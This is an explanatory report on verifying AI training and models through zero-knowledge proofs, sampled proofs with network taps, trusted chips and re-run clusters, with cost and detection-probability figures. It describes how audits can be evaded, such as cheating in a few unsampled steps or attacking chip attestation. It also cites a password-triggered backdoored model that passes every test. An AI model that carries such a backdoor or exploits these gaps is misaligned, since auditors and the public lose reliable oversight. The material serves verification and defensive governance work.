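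If training provers improved as much, the computation they need might fall close to the figure in the first row. Nobody has shown that they can, and even if they did, the proof would take dozens of times as much computation as the training. A 2026 proposal would avoid most of this computation by proving only a sample of the training steps.

Baker and colleagues raise another objection, which faster provers would not remove. The proof systems they reviewed hide the model's weights but not its architecture, because the verifier has to know which circuit it is checking. Developers often treat the architecture as a trade secret.

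### Testing the finished model instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving training by leaving the training out. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well the finished model does on a test, in this order:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the score.

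The developer sees the texts only after it has committed to the weights and can no longer change them, because otherwise it could train the model on the texts.

The usual score is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct next tokens. If the model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8), or about 2.3. If it gave each correct token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. The auditor can also compare the losses on texts about two groups of people to test for bias, or measure the loss on suitable refusals to test how likely the model is to decline harmful requests.

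All of this needs only forward passes, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes about two minutes per billion parameters, but the developer does it only once per model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a test with 1,000 texts of 512 tokens would take a day and a half on one GPU.

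Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers and adding up the results. They did not time complete proofs. For the larger range of models, they also estimated some of the operation times from measurements at other sizes. The real times could be longer, but they would have to be enormously longer to approach the time needed to prove the training.

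### What a good score leaves open

A valid zkLLMPoT proof shows only that the committed model earned a certain score on certain texts, although it is called a proof of training. The proof would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on stolen data or copied it from a competitor.

Testing a model can sometimes give evidence about its training data. If a model predicts a private document suspiciously well, it was probably trained on that document. But a poor prediction doesn't show that the document was absent, because models forget or never memorise much of their training data. A proof of every training step could settle the question for a declared run if the developer also proved that the document was not in the committed dataset.

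Some promises about training cannot be checked from the outside. Differentially private training limits the influence of each person's record by capping its gradient and adding random noise. A model trained without the noise might pass the same tests, so an auditor needs evidence about the training steps. Proofs of these steps exist for small models. Xia and colleagues cite one system that takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example for networks with up to 11.2 million parameters.

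A score also can't show how much computing the developer used, since an efficient run and a wasteful one can produce equally good models. A proof of training gives more information about this because it fixes the number of steps and the size of each. But it covers only the declared run, and Baker and colleagues treat ruling out undeclared work as a separate task.

Safety is hard to establish with either kind of proof. A model that behaves well unless a prompt contains a secret password, and then helps with anything, will pass every test that lacks the password. A proof of training wouldn't expose the problem by itself, because the developer could have followed the declared procedure exactly on data that taught the model the password. Someone would still have to find the suspicious examples in the data, which a zero-knowledge proof hides from them. Liang and colleagues warn against reading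 their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

zkLLMPoT hides the developer's weights from the auditor, but the developer sees every test text. The auditor therefore needs new texts for the next model, and may not want to share some tests at all, such as detailed questions about biological weapons.

In principle, the developer can use the same commitment for the audit and for later inference proofs, so that customers know they are getting the audited model. Both proofs must then use the same rounded copy of the weights and the same type of commitment. Balan and colleagues call for tools that link such proofs efficiently, since most existing work covers one stage at a time.

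## Combining sampled proofs with trusted hardware

Even if proofs took no extra computation, a developer could prove every step of one training run while secretly carrying out another. Baker and colleagues point out that the undeclared run could take place on a cluster that verifiers know about or on a hidden one. On a known cluster, a verifier can try to account for all the GPU time. For example, 10,000 GPUs provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days, so if the declared runs used 6.5 million, the developer has to explain the other 700,000. But the verifier needs a way to tell what the chips were doing. Power meters give only a rough idea, because a busy chip may be using anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity. To find hidden clusters, verifiers would have to track chips from the factory onwards, or rely on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

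In a declared run, the developer produces all the commitments, and a proof shows only that the committed values are consistent with each other, not which machines produced them. A developer could therefore carry out a small, harmless run elsewhere and present it as the work of its main cluster. To rule this out, a verifier needs an independent source of evidence, such as a network tap that passively records traffic between machines, or a chip that signs a statement about what it is running.

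### A design for pre-training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed combining proofs with network taps. Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, and works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
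2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The hashes form a chain, so the developer can't change an old entry without changing all the later ones.
3. Taps that belong to the auditor hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once the chain is complete, the auditor signs it and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the auditor will check.
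5. The developer re-runs the chosen steps from stored weights. It then proves that the chosen values are correct and match the published hashes.

If the developer knew the seed earlier, it could cheat only in places that the auditor wasn't going to check.

The layer from the earlier examples has weights [1 2; 3 4], input (5, 6) and outputs (17, 39). If the auditor picks the second output, the proof shows that 3·5 + 4·6 = 39 and that all five numbers match the commitments, without revealing any of them. If the layer sent its output to another server, the proof also shows that 39 appears in the right place in the message the tap recorded. To pass this check with an invented run, a developer would have had to send matching messages through the real cables at the time.

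The design checks individual values because sumcheck needs exact arithmetic and GPUs round their results. Each proof reproduces the GPU's floating-point operations, including the rounding, which avoids using a fixed-point copy that might differ from the original. This takes about 90 constraints (the basic equations in a proof) for each multiplication and addition. Checking every matrix entry in one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints. At an assumed speed of a million constraints per second on each GPU, that is about 1.5 billion GPU-hours, or roughly 50 times what Meta used for the whole training run. Checking a sample from every layer would take about 7,000 GPU-hours.

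The architecture also stays secret, which addresses one of Baker and colleagues' objections to earlier proofs. The auditor sees only a hash of the training procedure and can infer little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a $100 million training run:

| Part of the design | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
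| Making the GPUs give identical results every time | 1.6% to 8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% | estimate |
| Sampled proofs | about 0.3% | estimate |
| Total | about 2% to 10% | estimate |

They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system. The only measured overhead rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the training texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so it may be higher for longer texts.

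### What sampling can miss

Sampling works well within a single matrix. The auditor checks 4,605 random entries, and if 1% of all entries are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. But if only 0.01% are wrong, the auditor finds at least one wrong entry only 37% of the time.

A developer can lower the chance of being caught by cheating in only a few steps. Suppose a run has a million steps, the developer cheats in 100 of them and the auditor checks 1,000 at random. The chance of catching at least one bad step is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. If the developer cheats in only one step, the chance falls to 0.1%.

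A single bad step can do serious damage, because a developer could use it to replace the weights with those from an undeclared run and then train honestly from there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their scheme "detection-grade".

To catch those 100 bad steps 95% of the time, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 steps. Proving a sample from every layer of one step costs an estimated $14,000, so checking them all this way would cost $420 million, over four times the cost of training. Checking one operation in each step would cost about $12 per step, or $360,000 in total. This might catch a crude swap, because the new weights wouldn't follow from the old weights and the gradients. But a more careful cheater could invent gradients to explain the change, so the auditor would have to check the gradients too.

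The 0.3% estimate for the proofs assumes that most checks are cheap, with only ten full-step checks in a run of 100,000 steps. A thousand full-step checks would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The full-step price also assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens, while Llama's batches contained millions. A weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from every token, so checking one gradient for a full batch would take far more work unless the auditor also sampled within the batch.

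Storage is another gap in the estimate, which covers only the weights from the latest 100 steps (81 TB). If the auditor can wait until training ends and then pick any step, the developer has to keep the weights from every step or recreate them from older checkpoints. Auditing the run in shorter windows would avoid this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't yet worked out the full security guarantee for that version.

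Limits on computing power are much easier to check. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, about half the steps would use data outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would expose this 99% of the time. Extra training steps would also produce extra messages for the taps to record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The design is therefore better at detecting a run that is much too large than a few steps that secretly teach the model a password.

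Sampling involves the same trade-off in inference. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves only a random sample, which cuts the proving overhead per request by orders of magnitude but gives the auditor only a statistical guarantee.

### What is still missing

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training spread across several data centres, or traffic between GPUs inside one server. The first two gaps are serious because many leading models now depend on both. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determines which sub-network processes each token, so the developer would have to commit to those choices as well. In reinforcement learning, the proof would have to show that the training data the model generated came from the committed weights and random seed. Peigné-Lefebvre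 and colleagues think they can add support for both without redesigning the system.

They consider backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest part. They write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the GPU's own floating-point format. A shorter version of the claim elsewhere in the paper specifies only a model with at least a million parameters, which seems to contradict zkDL and Kaizen, since both proved training steps for networks with about 10 million. Those two systems used fixed-point arithmetic and other kinds of network, while VeriLoRA trained only adapters for its language models.

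The first target is a language model with a million parameters whose proved gradients match the GPU's exactly. This model would be about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If even this is impossible, the design will need to change.

Nobody has built an open, formally verified tap that can hash 400 gigabits of traffic a second. Auditors also need a reliable way to match the bytes on a cable to the values in a layer, because the communication software splits the data and partly sums it before sending it.

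Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. Any of these could look like cheating, but if the auditor excuses small errors, a developer could disguise cheating as hardware faults.

### Trusted chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) replaces the proof with a signature from the chip. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. In a process called attestation, the processor hashes the software when the program starts and signs the hash with a private key. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key is genuine. A customer can compare the hash with the one it expects and send its data only if they match. Someone still has to check that the software does what the developer claims.

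TEEs slow AI chips down far less than proofs do. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100. For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that inference slowed by 1% to 3% with the right settings and 30% to 40% with standard software, while training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and tested speed but not security. They also didn't measure traffic between servers, so the overhead for a frontier training run is still unknown. A TEE can also run mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning without a new kind of proof for each.

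The UK AI Security Institute has already used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues suggest that future chips could also help reveal undeclared computing. Each chip would sign a certificate for every job and securely count the certificates, so a developer couldn't hide one.

All this depends on the chip and its manufacturer being trustworthy. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's TEEs and related security features. In 2025, security researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine undermine its attestation. This is a serious weakness here because the developer under inspection often controls the machines. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million GPUs at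 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Rival states would also have to trust each other's suppliers. A Chinese inspector checking NVIDIA chips would rely on keys certified by an American company, and an American inspector checking Huawei chips would face the same problem.

TEEs can also interfere with taps. If the servers encrypt their traffic, a tap records only scrambled data. The developer would then have to share the keys with a secure device that both sides trust, or turn the encryption off.

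### Re-running the work

Another option is to re-run a sample of the training in a small cluster that both sides trust, as in Shavit's scheme. In the setup Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier would supply and guard the chips so that the developer can't rig the result. The developer would control everything that leaves the building, which might be only a yes or a no, so that the verifier can't steal the weights.

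Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a facility "a tall order". But once it existed, re-running a step could be much cheaper than proving one. A $100 million run with 100,000 steps averages $1,000 a step, compared with $14,000 for the sampled proof. The re-run would also check every value in the step. If the GPUs give identical results every time, the verifier wouldn't have to tolerate small differences, as it does in Shavit's scheme, although it would need the same type of chip.

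Re-running a sample of steps can miss a few bad ones. It can also reproduce the results of dishonest code, such as a "training" program that copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proof checker reduces this risk by accepting only a fixed list of operations.

The main advantage of a proof is that the verifier doesn't need access to the weights or to a shared building. Any number of states could check the same proof, but to rely on a trusted cluster, each would have to help secure it or trust the states that did.

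### What the verifier has to trust

| Approach | Extra cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proving every operation | 72 to 94 times for inference, about 1,000 times for training adapters | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Sampled proofs with taps | 2% to 10% of training (estimate) | The cryptography, the proof software and the taps |
| TEEs | 1% to 3% for inference, 10% to 13% for training on one server | The chip's manufacturer, supply chain and physical security |
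| Re-running a sample | The steps re-run, plus the trusted cluster | The cluster's chips, software and guards |

The cryptography is also open to doubt. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any of these proof systems. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency.

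Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design relies on two hash functions: SHA-256, which is widely used, and the much newer Poseidon, which requires less computation inside proofs. If a developer could find two sets of values with the same hash, it could commit to one and later substitute the other. TEEs depend on cryptography too, since anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could fake an attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI also develop the kind of models that auditors would want to check, so a prover might know of a weakness that the verifier doesn't.

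### Proofs first or hardware first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue against waiting for custom verification chips. They estimate that designing, manufacturing, certifying and installing such chips would take six to ten years, and only a few companies could make them. Their system would work with existing GPUs and could be ready in about three years.

Some verification hardware could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart consider the FlexHEG, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They think one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also favour separate devices in some settings, because engineers can build them for security without slowing down the AI chip. TEEs are available now, and may be good enough for a customer who trusts the manufacturer and mainly wants to know which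 model is answering.

The proof-based design also needs new hardware. Its strongest version relies on taps that don't exist yet. An early version could use network cards that sign their own records, but the verifier would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

For an agreement between rival states, it makes sense to start with the taps, the hashes and the GPU settings that make results repeatable. A trusted cluster could use all three to re-run training steps and check the results, even if proving backpropagation turns out to be too hard.
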